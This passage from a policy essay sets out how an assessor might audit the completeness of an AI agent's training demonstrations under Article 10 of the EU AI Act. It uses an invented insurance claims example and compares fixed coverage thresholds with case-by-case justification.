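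The distance also roughly doubles each time the strength of the prior opinion doubles, which implies that it would be close to zero without that opinion. The distance would be that small if the counts representing real driving had the same proportions as the test scenarios. The example shows how to do the calculation but is weak evidence that the method would detect an unrepresentative dataset. The researchers leave comparisons on larger, more realistic datasets to future work, and warn that both sets of data often come from the same limited source.

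A small distance from the reference sample isn't evidence that a dataset is complete. If staged burglaries make up 0.3% of claims, leaving them out adds at most 0.003 to the distance. Deliberate oversampling can add much more. The dataset with 300 fraud files is 0.30 from the reference sample, compared with 0.20 for the original.

### An assessor's procedure

As adopted in 2024, the Act lets providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses. An outside check of the dataset before the system goes into use may therefore depend on whether a buyer asks for one. The procedure below would suit an assessor working for either a buyer or a regulator.

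The assessor should first make sure that the dataset can't change during the assessment. The developer can supply a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, along with training logs that contain the same hash. Without the matching logs, the developer could hand over a better dataset than the one it trained on.

| Step | Access needed | How a developer could pass with an incomplete dataset |
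|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the stated range and collection records | Dated design documents, sales material and records of discarded recordings | Draw the range around the existing data, or never start recording the hard cases |
| 2. Retag a random sample | Raw recordings, the labelling rules and a person who knows the work | Use correct labels that are too broad to show the gap |
| 3. Recompute coverage | All the raw recordings and an independent sample of real cases | Add a single example to each empty category |
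| 4. Run a sealed test | The finished system, in a place where the developer can't see the cases | Rely on what the underlying model already knew, or on a test with the same gap |
| 5. Search incident logs | Complaints, corrections and overrides, including those held by customers | File new kinds of failure under familiar types, or have no log yet |

The assessor compares the stated range with the contract, the sales material and every earlier version, in case the developer redrew it to exclude a gap. The assessor can also use payment records to check whether the collection records are complete. If the invented insurer paid staff for 1,360 recordings but lists only 1,000, the assessor can ask about the other 360. Payment records won't reveal cases nobody tried to record, so the assessor should also ask the demonstrators which work they were told to skip.

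An assessor would do better to retag all 20 suspected frauds in the invented files, along with random samples of the other classes, without seeing the developer's labels. A random tenth of the files would contain only about two suspected frauds. Suppose the assessor also rereads 200 of the 900 routine files and finds four frauds that the handlers missed. The assessor could then estimate that the 900 files include about 18 missed frauds, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 45. Each of these files could teach the agent to pay a fraudulent claim.

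The assessor should report agreement with the developer's labels separately for each class, since someone who tagged every file as routine would match 90% of the labels.

To check coverage, the assessor needs the raw recordings, because a summary table can hide duplicates, generated copies and definitions chosen to make coverage look better. The result is also easy to manipulate if it counts only whether a combination is present. In the invented dataset, six well-chosen files, only three of them frauds, would fill all 18 missing pairs and raise pairwise coverage from 71% to 100%. The assessor should also report how many recordings each category has and how many different people made them.

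In a sealed test, the assessor supplies new cases and blocks real payments. If the agent must run on the developer's servers, the developer could save the cases, so the assessor should use them only once. A good score on home fraud may be all a buyer needs, but Article 10 concerns the datasets, so the assessor should also test the underlying model as it was before training on the demonstrations.

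**Incident logs.** Suppose the insurer's incident log lists 40 wrongly paid claims from last year, and seven of them belong to four types that appear in none of the demonstrations. Those types are definite gaps, but seven in 40 isn't an estimate of how common they are, because the log contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. The assessor should read the original complaints, since staff may have filed an unfamiliar fraud under "customer error". For a new system, the mistakes of the people who did the work before it are a reasonable substitute. Another insurer's log may also include schemes that this one has never detected.

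The assessor can also use the steps to check one another, by retagging the files more finely with types found in the incident logs and by using the discarded recordings to choose cases for the sealed test.

### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case justification

A regulator could require every dataset to reach a fixed score, such as 95% pairwise coverage. Two assessors with the same files and the same list should then get the same answer, buyers could compare suppliers, and a developer couldn't persuade an assessor to overlook a poor result.

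The trouble is that a developer who controls the list can raise its score without recording anything.

| How the insurer defines the range (invented figures) | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Coverage, counting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Without claims in Polish or Turkish | 45 | 39 | 87% |
| The same, with disputes and fraud merged | 37 | 36 | 97% |

The first change would be legitimate if the agent never received claims in those languages. The second is hard to defend, because handlers treat fraud differently from ordinary disputes. The final score passes the threshold whether or not the changes are justified.

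Supporters of thresholds can reply that the number is worth keeping if a regulator or an industry body writes the list instead of the developer. But a shared list may not suit any particular user well. It could include travel claims that one insurer never handles and omit a kind of fraud that only another insurer sees. It would also need frequent revision, because fraudsters change their methods.

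Article 10 requires data that suit the intended purpose, so a provider can concentrate on the cases where mistakes do the most harm. For example, an insurer can justify including hundreds of fraud files and few routine ones, and a robotics company can explain why lighting matters more for its robot than table colour.

Justifications are hard to compare, however. One insurer might argue that 20 fraud files are enough because fraud is rare, while another might record 300 because fraud is expensive. Without a common scale, an assessor could approve the weaker dataset because its justification is more persuasive. The law's wording doesn't help much because terms like "sufficiently" are hard to standardise. Davenport similarly asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" in the Act's rules on using sensitive data to correct bias. His working group had left those rules out.

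A regulator could instead standardise how developers measure and report coverage, without setting a required level for most types of situation. Every developer would report the same measures against a list of these types that an outsider had approved, and explain each shortfall. Fixed minimums would apply only to situations where a mistake could do serious harm. They would count recordings from different demonstrators, so a developer couldn't meet them with several convenient recordings from one person. This would take more effort than checking a single score, because someone who knows the work has to review the list.

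A common list is probably more realistic for driving than for claims handling. Different companies' cars drive on the same roads in many of the same conditions, whereas each insurer has its own products, customers and rules about when to pay.
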